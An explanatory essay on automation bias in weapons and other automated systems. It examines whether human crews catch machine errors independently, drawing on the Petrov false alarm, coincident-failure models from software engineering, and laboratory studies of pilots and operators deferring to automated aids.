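# Automation bias and whether human operators are an independent check on machine errors in weapons fleets

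## Why human crews are expected to fail differently from identical machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI risks, lists aviation, task monitoring and medical diagnosis among the settings where researchers have found it. The bias matters for weapons because armed forces now rely on software for much of the work of finding and identifying targets, and count on people to catch its mistakes.

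In an air-defence battery, which consists of a radar, launchers and a crew, the software can classify an approaching object and then wait for the crew's consent before launching a missile. Decision-support systems are less directly involved in the launch. They recommend a target or an action, which a person approves or rejects. In both cases the person serves partly as a safeguard, which is most useful if people make different mistakes from the machines they supervise and from one another. Automation bias can reduce both differences.

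*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses the usual terms for the person's position. With a human in the loop, the machine stops and waits for a person to approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine carries on unless the person intervenes. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time.

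The American C-RAM system, which protects bases from rockets, artillery and mortars, has a person in the loop. Its software tracks incoming rounds, aims the weapon and marks off a no-fire sector around friendly aircraft. An operator then verifies that the target is a rocket or mortar round and presses a button. In 2016 at least 30 countries had similar defensive systems with a mode that puts the person on the loop instead, because a salvo can arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot.

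### Common-mode failure

Suppose a hundred batteries run the same classifier, the program that sorts radar returns into aircraft, missiles and clutter. A friendly aircraft crosses the front at an angle that produces a misleading return, and the classifier labels it an incoming missile. Every battery makes the same mistake because they all run the same code, so the other ninety-nine provide no independent check on the first. If the software can fire without human consent, all hundred batteries fire.

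Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which several units fail at once from one cause. Scharre gives the example of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where the 2011 tsunami topped the flood walls and knocked out twelve of the thirteen backup generators. Software can cause such a failure without a natural disaster. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line, a foreseeable condition that testing had missed.

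The error rate of a single weapon is a poor guide to the danger posed by a fleet, meaning all the weapons or batteries that run the same software, together with their crews. Scharre grants that a classifier might well misread fewer aircraft than a person would. But he worries about the total damage that every weapon of one type could do if they all began to fail together, including heavy civilian casualties, escalation in a crisis, or "mass fratricide", the killing of one's own side on a large scale.

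### The diversity argument

Scharre contrasts identical machines with people, who reach different conclusions in the same situation. He writes that although one person's mistake can kill many, thousands of people are extremely unlikely to make "precisely the same mistake in precisely the same way". If each battery had its own crew, some crews would fire on the friendly aircraft and others would hold fire, so the batteries would not all fail together. He offers this as common sense and cites no experiment for it.

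Crews can also stop a weapon after it has made a mistake. Scharre compares a person in the loop to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a falling stock market. Each engagement needs the crew's consent, so a crew that has seen one missile go wrong can withhold the next. He credits the crews of the Patriot air-defence system with regaining control in this way after it shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. But halting a weapon after a visible failure is much easier than refusing the first shot, because the crew only has to learn that the failure happened. To refuse the first shot, the crew has to doubt the label before anything else has gone wrong. If a hundred batteries meet the misleading return in the same minute, their crews must decide on the first shot without an earlier failure to warn them.

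The diversity argument needs two premises. The first is that a crew's errors are independent of its own machine's, so the crew is as likely to be wrong when the machine is wrong as when it is right. The second is that crews' errors are independent of one another's, so a mistake at one battery does not change the chance of a mistake at another.

In an example with invented numbers, each crew, judging for itself, would wrongly approve the shot one time in ten. If both premises hold, about ten of the hundred batteries fire on the friendly aircraft, and the chance that all of them do is practically nil. If the crews instead accept whatever label is on the screen, all hundred fire. A third possibility is that the crews ignore the label and are still wrong only one time in ten, but their common training leads them all to read the return alike. All hundred then fire in about one such incident in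 ten, and none fire in the rest. The average is still ten missiles per incident, as with fully independent crews, but the mass failure that the crews were there to prevent can happen again.

The argument that crews fail independently of machines has some merit, because software can fail in ways that no person would. Scharre describes a study in which image classifiers labelled patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. Anyone who saw the pictures would have recognized the mistake. But an operator has to see the picture to do so, and one whose screen shows only a symbol for "missile" has little basis for disagreeing with the machine.

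An episode from the Kosovo air campaign, which Scharre also recounts, shows how a separate view of the target can lead an operator to divert a weapon. In April 1999 an American weapons officer was using coordinates from an operations centre to steer a guided weapon towards a point where planners expected a Serbian radar. The picture from the weapon's sensor cleared twelve seconds before impact and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer turned the weapon into an empty field.

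*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes the human in the loop as a form of redundancy, comparable to a skydiver's reserve parachute, as some participants in the weapons talks in Geneva had done. UNIDIR warns that this backup may not be reliable. Operators often have gaps in their understanding of how the machine behaves and get weak feedback about what it will do next. They may also take more risks because they believe a safeguard exists, and they may fall into automation bias. Unlike a reserve parachute, a crew can become less reliable when the main system looks fine, because its members may grow less vigilant.

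UNIDIR concludes that human-machine teams would probably not be enough on their own to prevent lethal accidents. Scharre concedes that operators with unwarranted trust in the machine are in the loop "in name only", and he calls for training and a culture that keep them active. They disagree about how much such remedies can achieve. Neither gives a rate at which operators catch errors, so it is hard to say who is right.

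Human crews may be less independent of one another than the diversity argument assumes. UNIDIR notes, in another context, that organisations with good safety records, such as aircraft-carrier crews and air traffic control centres, recognise that averting errors requires reducing human variability. A military that drills its crews until they respond alike gains reliability but loses some of the variety on which the diversity argument relies. Ordinary biases, such as looking for evidence that confirms existing beliefs, may also lead many people to make similar errors. If every crew defers to the same software, the crews will agree with one another even if they never communicate.

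### Errors of trust and distrust

Automation bias produces two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI programs that audit software for security flaws, defines in the standard way. A commission error is acting on a wrong output from the machine, as when the crew fires on the friendly aircraft because the screen shows a missile. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a real missile arrives without a label and nobody reacts. The hundred batteries in the example are at risk of commission errors, but a blind spot in shared software could equally leave a whole fleet undefended.

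People can also trust a machine too little. Algorithm aversion is the rejection of a machine's advice when following it would have been better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on collaboration between people and AI, places it at the opposite end of a spectrum from automation bias. Any measure of human checking has to account for algorithm aversion, because a crew that refused every shot would catch all of the machine's false alarms but fail to defend against any real attack.

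According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people defer to automated systems because they overlook signs of error, believe the system's judgement is better than their own, and prefer mental shortcuts. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public, adds two reasons specific to soldiers: the pressure to decide quickly and the average officer's limited technical understanding of AI risk. It also emphasizes automation bias more than aversion, because current AI systems often produce plausible falsehoods rather than break down in obvious ways.

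### Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

When people speak of a human in the loop, they presumably have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov, as Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*. Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was in charge of an early-warning satellite centre south of Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983, when its computers reported the launch of an American missile, then of four more. Thirty years later, he recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that the system had rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". He nevertheless reported to his superiors, correctly, that the alarm was false. The likely cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile field in Montana into the satellite's sensors, according to Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) in *False alarm, nuclear danger*.

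Petrov had reasons for doubt that did not come from the algorithm. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that the visual picture from the satellite did not confirm a launch, although a check of the equipment and software had found no malfunction. Radar operators told Petrov that they had registered no missiles. He reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and its reliability was in question. Even so, he later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50.

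Petrov's decision mattered less than the popular version, in which he saved the world, suggests. The alarm had apparently gone up the chain of command automatically, and Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before retaliating. Podvig, writing for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), counted at least three layers of assessment above Petrov's centre. He thinks the alarm would probably have come to nothing anyway, though he has no doubt that Petrov made the right decision.

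The case shows that a person under great pressure can correctly reject a machine's high-confidence output when they have other evidence, but not how often people do so or whether the next officer on the roster would have done the same.

Petrov told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to give and obey orders, that he alone on the team had had a civilian education, and that anyone else on shift would have raised the alarm. If he was right, those officers would have made the same mistake for the same reason, which weakens the case that crews fail independently. Petrov also had reason to be sceptical, since Soviet operators widely regarded their warning systems as unreliable. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.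 An officer using a more reliable satellite system might therefore have been more likely to trust its alarm.

Podvig reports that in the mid-1970s a technical malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. One division-level centre obeyed, while the others recognised the order as a mistake and did not follow the standard procedure. This roughly fits the diversity argument, but the same thing would have happened if the order had contained an oddity obvious to almost everyone. In that case, a more convincing false order might have deceived most of the centres at once.

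Keating contrasts the Petrov case with an incident that CNN reported in September 2026. American forces were preparing to board a Chinese ship, with military planes already in the air, because an analyst using AI had produced an intelligence report that misidentified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. Somebody discovered that error too, though late, and it remains unclear how. Both sides of the argument can find such stories, but the value of the human check depends on how often people catch the machine's errors, which the stories don't show.

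## How to measure whether a reviewer's errors depend on the machine's

A crew's value as a check depends on how often it is wrong in the cases the machine gets wrong, and the crew's overall error rate doesn't show that. Engineers have worked on this problem since the 1980s, first for pairs of computer programs and later for people who use computer advice.

### The product rule

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an air-defence system mislabels 2% of the tracks it follows, a track being one moving object on the radar. Crews who judge the same tracks without seeing the label get 10% wrong. If the two sets of errors are independent, crew and machine are wrong together on 10% of 2%, or 0.2% of tracks. This is the product rule for independent checks:

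P(both wrong) = P(machine wrong) × P(human wrong)

The rule makes even a mediocre check look valuable. It implies that these crews would catch nine-tenths of the machine's mistakes, even though they err five times as often as it does.

This measure applies only to harms that need two errors. If launching an interceptor requires both the software's label and the crew's consent, a wrongful shot happens only when both are wrong. One error is enough to let a real missile through, since either the software or the crew can prevent the interceptor's launch. The consent step therefore reduces wrongful shots but also leads to more missed attacks, and a full assessment would measure the two separately.

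### Cases that are hard for everyone

Hardware engineers often assume that parts fail independently because they wear out at unrelated times. In the NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved that this assumption holds for programs that separate teams write to one specification only if every input is equally likely to make a program fail.

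Their illustration uses two coins. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. The conditions are equally likely, so each coin lands tails half the time overall, and the product rule predicts two tails in 25% of tosses. In fact, two tails occur 16% of the time under the first condition and 36% under the second, or 26% overall. Neither coin affects the other, but a tail on the first makes it more likely that the 60% condition holds, and therefore that the second coin also lands tails.

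For software, let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on input x. Two separately written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product rule. The second measures how much difficulty varies from one input to another, and it can't be negative. It is a special case of covariance, a measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together. Here both programs have the same difficulty function θ, so the covariance is the variance of θ.

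A low error rate does not protect against this effect. Eckhardt and Lee took a hypothetical population of programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs and had groups of them vote on each answer. Five programs would bring the group's failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but seventeen were needed with the spread of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee thought reasonable to expect.

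The gap can be far larger. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a contrived example in which a program fails on 0.58% of demands and almost all the failures fall on two kinds of demand. The product rule predicts that two programs will fail together on about 3 in 100,000 demands, but they do so on about 370.

Littlewood and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written programs on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, groups of three that decided by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. A reviewer whose errors partly depend on the machine's can still be worth having, but the benefit has to be measured.

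### Different methods and the sign of the covariance

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by deliberately different methods, for example in different programming languages. An input that is hard under method A may be easy under method B, so each method has its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

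The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard under both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard under one tend to be easy under the other, and joint failures are then rarer than the product rule predicts. In theory, forced diversity can therefore do better than independence, but Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming that it does in a real system. When Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from experiments, it was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative only in a rather contrived study with planted errors.

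The diversity argument for human crews is that a person and a classifier find different returns hard, so the covariance is small or even negative. But heavy clutter or a pilot flying an unusual route may confuse both, which would raise the covariance. The formula doesn't determine which is the case, and it holds only if neither party sees the other's answer before judging.

### A reader who sees the machine's output

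In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) dropped that condition. They modelled a program that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays for a human reader, who then decides whether to recall the patient for tests.

Strigini and colleagues considered two orders of review. In the first, the reader examines the films alone, then looks at the computer's marks and reconsiders. If readers did this faithfully, detection failures by reader and machine would be linked only through the difficulty of the films, and the covariance formula would apply. In the second, the reader sees the films and marks together, and the marks may bias the reader's judgement. Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers told to follow the first order would always do so, because they might unconsciously slip into the second. Their model therefore allows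 any kind of influence.

It sorts cases into classes of similar difficulty and uses three probabilities for each class x: that the machine is wrong, that the human is wrong given that the machine is wrong, and that the human is wrong given that the machine is right. The difference between the last two is

t(x) = P(human wrong | machine wrong) − P(human wrong | machine right)

where the bar means "given that". If t(x) is 0, the human does equally well whether or not the machine is right. If it is 1, the human is right exactly when the machine is.

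Their worked example covers only patients who have cancer, so every error is a missed cancer. The numbers are illustrative, though Strigini and colleagues consider their size realistic. The last row below follows from the other two.

| Cases in the field | Share of cases | Machine misses | Reader misses when machine misses | Reader misses when machine is right | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 18% | 14% | 0.04 |
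| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 90% | 40% | 0.50 |
| All | 100% | 10.4% | 46% | 16% | 0.31 |

Overall, the machine fails on 10.4% of cases and the reader on 18.9%. If their errors were independent, both would fail on 2.0% of cases, but both fail on 4.8%. The coincident-failure ratio is the observed joint failure rate divided by the rate expected under independence, here about 2.5. A ratio of 1 means the errors are independent, and a higher ratio means the reader and machine fail together more often than they would by chance.

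In the example, improving the machine helps more on difficult cases than on easy ones. Cutting its misses tenfold on easy cases lowers the reader's failure rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because readers hardly respond to the marks on those films. The same cut on difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%. Even with a perfect machine, the failure rate would be 16.6% if readers kept reacting to it in the same way.

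Strigini and colleagues warn against reading t as a measure of how far the machine sways the reader. A class of films might have a high t because readers rely on the machine's marks, or because it mixes easier films, on which the reader and the machine usually both succeed, with harder ones, on which both usually fail. In the second case, t could be high even if no reader ever looked at a mark.

An analyst who didn't know that there were two classes would find the t of 0.31 in the bottom row of the table, although t is only 0.04 for nine cases in ten. About half of the excess joint failures come from mixing the classes. If readers had failed at the same rate within each class whatever the machine did, the reader and the machine would still have failed together on 3.4% of cases. The other half may not all come from the machine's influence on readers, because the difficult class may itself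 contain hard and very hard films. Using finer classes reduces the problem, but an analyst can't know when they are fine enough.

### Separating shared difficulty from deference

The invented air-defence system can be used to separate the two sources. The machine mislabels 2% of tracks, and crews working alone err on 10% of all tracks. Suppose these crews err on 25% of the tracks the machine mislabels, because those tracks are harder than average. Crew and machine are then both wrong on 0.5% of tracks, instead of the 0.2% expected if their errors were independent. The whole increase comes from shared difficulty, because these crews never saw the machine's labels.

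If the crews see the label before they decide, and err on 60% of the mislabelled tracks, joint failure rises to 1.2%. In 100,000 tracks, the machine makes 2,000 mistakes. Fully independent crews would repeat 200 of them, crews working alone would repeat 500, and crews who had seen the label would repeat 1,200. The 700 added by seeing the label are due to deference. Hiding the label until the crew has decided could prevent those 700, but not the 300 that come from shared difficulty.

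Another invented figure helps show why simpler comparisons fail. When the label is right, crews who see it err on only 2% of tracks.

| Crews' error rate | No label shown | Label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks the machine gets right | 9.7% | 2% |
| Tracks the machine gets wrong | 25% | 60% |
| All tracks | 10% | 3.2% |

Comparing crews with and without the system would show that it cut errors by two-thirds. That would be a good reason to use it, but the average would hide that crews had become more than twice as likely to repeat the machine's mistakes. If researchers studied only crews with the system, they would find error rates of 60% on mislabelled tracks and 2% on correctly labelled ones, a t of 0.58, and might attribute the whole difference to deference. Yet crews who saw no label also did worse on the mislabelled tracks, by about 15 percentage points.

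The coincident-failure ratio can mislead here too. It is nearly eight times as high for the crews with labels (about 19) as for the crews without them (2.5), but the crews with labels have only a little more than twice as many joint failures. The gap in the ratio is so large partly because the crews with labels make fewer errors overall, which lowers the number of joint failures expected by chance. The ratio measures dependence, and it indicates little about harm unless the joint failure rate is reported with it.

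Dependence also changes what a commander should conclude when crew and machine agree. The label alone is wrong 2% of the time. If the crew's errors were independent of the machine's, the crew's agreement would cut the chance of error to about 0.2%. Agreement from crews who have seen the label cuts it only to about 1.2%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models "correlation neglect", in which people treat the AI's signal as separate from their own and so count the overlapping evidence twice.

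### A test with three arms

A valid test needs three groups of crews to judge the same tracks, one with no advice, one with correct advice and one with wrong advice. Deference is the difference in errors between the wrong-advice and no-advice groups, and the machine's help is the difference between the correct-advice and no-advice groups. To find shared difficulty, testers compare the no-advice group's errors on tracks that the real machine mislabels with that group's errors on the other tracks.

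Strigini and colleagues point out that a person who ignores bad advice won't necessarily do as well as a person who never got it. Readers who had come to distrust the computer completely would have a t of zero, but its marks might still distract them and make them do worse than readers working alone. The no-advice group is the one most easily left out, on the assumption that this doesn't happen.

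Testers should show each track in all three conditions, using a different crew for each. Otherwise the wrong advice will fall mostly on hard tracks and the right advice on easy ones, and testers will again mistake the difficulty of the tracks for deference to the machine. Since a real classifier gives one answer per track, testers have to plant some of the labels. They can detect deference by planting mistakes on easy tracks, but they need the machine's own mistakes to learn whether the tracks it gets wrong are also hard for crews.

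A test also needs enough machine errors for a reliable count, and their frequency may change how reviewers behave. Strigini and colleagues note that cancers make up less than 1% of screened cases but a much larger share of trial cases, which could change how readers perform. Crews who see a mislabelled track every few minutes may likewise grow warier than crews who see one a month. If so, the test would understate how much crews defer to the machine in the field.

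*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives data from seven clinical studies that come close to this design. Clinicians recorded their own diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision, so we know how they judged the cases the AI got wrong before they saw its answer. Five studies used simulated AI, whose mistakes depend on the experimenters' design. The two with real tools gave very different results.

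In one of them, 21 endoscopists diagnosed growths in the bowel from 504 video clips. Each doctor's verdict on a clip counted as one reading. Without the AI's advice, they were wrong in 23% of all readings, but in 48% of the readings where the AI was wrong. After seeing its wrong answer, they were wrong in 58%. Shared difficulty added about 25 percentage points to their error rate, and the change after seeing the AI's answer added another 10. Where the AI was right, its answer cut their error rate from 14% to between 5% and 6%, so the doctors made fewer errors overall with its advice.

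In the other study, of spinal X-rays, the doctors' errors looked almost independent of the AI's. Orthopaedic doctors working alone erred in 21% of all readings and in 22% of those the AI got wrong. When they saw the AI's wrong answers, their errors on those readings fell from 14 to 9. With only 64 such readings this is thin evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a ratio measured on one task applies to another.

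Neither study had a group that took a second look without advice, which would have shown how often people change their minds anyway. In about 4% of the bowel readings, the doctor's first answer matched the AI's but the doctor then changed it, which deference can't explain. Recording a diagnosis first may also have made the doctors more likely to keep it, so the figures in Campagner and colleagues could understate deference where the machine's answer comes first.

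### Estimating the ratio with planted errors

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the coincident-failure ratio its name and a way to estimate it. The setting is software security, where a builder writes code and a reviewer looks for flaws in it. The ratio, ρ, is the share of the builder's output that is flawed and gets past the reviewer, divided by the product of two rates: how often the builder produces flaws, and how often the reviewer misses flaws that come from another source. This simplifies to

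ρ = (reviewer's miss rate on the builder's own flaws) ÷ (reviewer's miss rate on planted flaws)

For an air-defence crew, the ratio would be the rate at which it approves the machine's own mislabels divided by the rate at which it approves mislabels planted by testers. Ghanem recommends calculating a separate ratio for each type of flaw, since a reviewer may be independent of the builder on one type and not on another. He also recommends measuring again after every model update.

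Planted errors make this a fairer comparison in one respect, because both rates concern cases where there is something to catch. But the estimate can fail to detect dependence when the planted mislabels look just like the machine's own. A crew that approves every label will miss all the errors of both kinds, so its ρ will be exactly 1, the value for independence. The plain ratio would show that crew's dependence. If the machine is wrong on 2% of tracks and the crew copies it, the two fail together on 2%, against 0.04% under independence, a ratio of 50. Ghanem's estimate therefore needs to be reported with the crew's catch rate, and Ghanem does list the catch rate on planted faults among the signs of effective oversight.

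The formula behind ρ assumes that builder and reviewer err independently on any given case. Ghanem accepts that this assumption fails when reviewers read the machine's verdict before forming a view, and predicts that ρ will be higher when they see the verdict first than when they record their own judgement first. Other experiments support this prediction indirectly, but Ghanem reports no direct test of it.

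### The case for weakly correlated errors

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, is more optimistic about combining people and machines. Radpour objects to a laboratory-safety benchmark whose designers judged AI models unsafe for spotting fewer than 70% of hazards. Radpour argues that such a tool can still be a useful second check, because people miss hazards through fatigue, narrow attention and growing used to risk, and machines don't fail in those ways. If a researcher catches 80% of hazards and an AI catches 70%, then by the product rule both miss only 6%. If the researcher is tired and catches 50%, both miss 15%, so adding the AI raises the share of hazards caught by 35 percentage points.

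The argument is sound in direction, but the size of the benefit depends on how correlated the errors are. If the researcher misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 30%, the share that both miss could be anywhere from zero to 20%. At 20%, the AI catches nothing that the researcher missed. If the errors were independent, both would miss 6% of hazards, and adding the AI would reduce the share missed by 14 percentage points. With a coincident-failure ratio of 2.5, as in the X-ray example, both would miss 15%, and the reduction would be only 5 points. In the simulations in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), adding an AI's signal likewise helped most when human and AI errors were negatively correlated, and helped less as the correlation rose.

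Radpour also cites a clinical study in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. That is a large benefit, but doctors' average error rate can fall even if they repeat more of the AI's mistakes, as in the invented air-defence table.

More direct evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers compare which pictures people and models get wrong. Their usual measure, error consistency, is 1 if two observers get exactly the same pictures wrong, and 0 if their results match only as often as their accuracy implies. *LAION-C* (2025) found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and models, so their errors overlap more than chance would produce, but far from completely. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) used distorted photographs and found that people's errors overlapped more with one another's than with those of any model tested. This supports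 Radpour's case for mixing people with machines, but it counts against the idea that human crews are independent of one another.

Machine errors may be becoming more like human errors. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, gave 45 models a set of 80 silhouettes that ten people had already tried to identify. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than the people, 30 shared fewer errors with people than people shared with each other, though the median was still 78% of the human level. The other four, all commercial models, matched the human level. On that task, replacing a second person with one of those four would not reduce the overlap in errors. The test was small, and identifying silhouettes is very different from interpreting radar tracks, but the result suggests that a model update could change how much the machine's errors overlap with a crew's.

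All these image studies had people and models judge the pictures separately, so they measure whether both find the same pictures hard, but not whether people defer to the models. Radpour's calculation has a similar limit. It assumes that a person working with an AI auditor misses hazards at the same rate as when working alone, and then acts on every correct warning. Radpour grants that the most dangerous situation arises when people defer uncritically to wrong outputs, because the errors then become correlated. In a system such as C-RAM, the operator checks the software instead. The product rule could hold there only if operators judged the target as they would have without seeing the software's answer.

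## Laboratory experiments on people who supervise automated aids

Some of the earliest measurements of deference to automation come from aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots either an automated or a traditional checklist for handling a simulated engine fire. The automated checklist advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Although other cockpit instruments contradicted this advice, 75% of the pilots who received it complied. Of the pilots with the traditional checklist, 25% shut down the wrong engine.

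### Omission and commission errors in a simulated flight

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who did the same task without one. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail.

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and responded when any of several gauges went into the red. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong recommendations, and told them the gauges and map were always accurate.

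The flights contained 100 events. The aid was silent on six of them and gave a wrong directive on another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed when the aid was silent (of 6) | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong directives followed (of 6) | 3.92 (65%) | No directives |
| Correct responses where the aid was right (of 88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses overall (of 100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

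Both groups faced the same six unannounced events, so the difficulty of the events cannot explain the gap of 38 percentage points. The students without an aid almost always noticed the events. The scoring was equally lenient for both groups, since pressing any button counted as noticing.

In the 1999 paper's experiment, students with the aid did better over all 100 events than students without it, because they gained about eleven correct responses where the aid was right and lost about six where it was wrong. The abstract states that students without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed.

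By the same figures, aided students were wrong on 53% of the events the aid got wrong and on less than 6% of the others. Student and aid failed together on 6.4% of events, which by a rough estimate is nearly five times the rate expected if their errors had been independent. The students varied a good deal. Nearly a quarter followed all six wrong directives, and only one followed none.

Pilots did no better in a more realistic simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that there were five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

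### Steady and varying reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) examined how the pattern of an aid's failures over time affects the people monitoring it. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described what appears to be the first of the 1993 paper's two experiments.

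Twenty-four adults tracked a target and managed an aircraft's fuel by hand while software watched four meters for malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. When the software caught one, it turned on a red light and corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the meter and press a key.

For half the participants, the software caught the same number of malfunctions in every block, either 14 or 9 of the 16. For the other half, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in every later block the people with varying software caught significantly more of the malfunctions that it missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for those with steady software stayed low. When the experimenters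 switched the software off for the last twenty minutes, the group that had used steady software still did not fully catch up.

In this experiment, people checked the steady software poorly whether it caught 14 malfunctions or 9, with no significant difference between the two. The less reliable version missed nearly half the malfunctions, which complicates the common view that people stop checking an aid because it is so reliable. But each version had only six users, too few to rule out a moderate effect of reliability. An air-defence crew that has worked for months with the same software is closer to the steady condition than to the varying one.

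In the second experiment, monitoring the meters was the participants' only task. They detected the software's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied.

### Why people follow the machine

The contrast between those two experiments is good evidence that reduced attention plays a part. People monitored badly when they had other work to do. They were partly following instructions, since the experimenters had told them to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks while also supervising the software. Parasuraman and colleagues also drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who meet a device in the same routine way settle early on a fixed view of it. But divided attention can't be the whole explanation. Jovchevski and colleagues report that Lyell and Coiera's later review found automation bias in people doing a single task, such as interpreting heart recordings.

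People may also use the machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for evidence. Mosier and her co-authors included this in their 1998 definition of automation bias, and Skitka told Aviation Today, "People like to take short cuts." This would explain why pilots who knew that one message was insufficient acted on it anyway. But people who follow a wrong directive may instead have looked at the other instruments and given them too little weight. In a 2010 review of the field, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found little evidence on which of the two happens.

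Parasuraman and Manzey traced automation bias to excessive trust. People learn to trust a machine from its good record, but they may also trust it before they have seen it work. In a 2002 experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human aid. Explaining why the automated aid might err increased participants' trust in it, even though they had been told that it made twice as many errors as they did.

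Skitka's results fit this account only partly. The aid announced 94% of events, but students estimated that it announced only 81%, so they followed it while underrating it. Still, students who thought it gave more bad directives made fewer errors of both kinds. (Her table of correlations shows this, although the accompanying text reads it the other way round.)

Looking away to check one alert can also make an operator miss another or fall behind on a different task. Jovchevski and colleagues describe earlier work by Skitka's group in which all the relevant data were easy to see. In that work, the belief that computers make better decisions strongly predicted whether people followed wrong advice. When the data were harder to obtain, attention and effort mattered more than such beliefs.

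Finally, people may feel less responsible for a task they share with a machine. Psychologists had observed "social loafing", in which people put in less effort in a group than alone. In one experiment that Skitka cites, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. In her own study, students who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors, and the correlation was stronger for commission errors (0.66) than for omission errors (0.44). The students answered after the task, so some may have been finding an explanation for their behaviour rather than reporting its cause.

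Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The simulator studies with pilots support the first claim, and the experiment in which students followed an aid they had been warned about supports the second. Instruction may still make errors less common, however. In a later experiment, Skitka reduced commission errors, but not omission errors, by teaching students about both.

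### Is deference a mistake?

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, object to the word "over-reliance". They argue that it lumps together several processes and implies that the operator is to blame for all of them. Their analysis covers omission errors by people using alerting systems, such as a radar display that highlights targets.

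Some of these errors can occur even when the operator doesn't trust the aid. An aid that produces many false alerts leaves the operator less time to check the rest of the screen. If a correct alert appears among several that are obviously false, the operator may dismiss them all, including the correct one.

Other errors result from a sensible policy, which Alberdi and colleagues call "normative reliance". If an aid rarely misses a target, the absence of an alert is good evidence that no target is there, so an operator with too much data to examine does well to search less where there is no alert. An aid can also change how much evidence an operator wants before raising an alarm. If the aid has increased the number of alarms and the organisation can handle only so many, the operator may reasonably stop raising alarms on borderline cases that the aid has not flagged. In both situations, operators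 can miss fewer targets overall while missing some that they would have caught without the aid.

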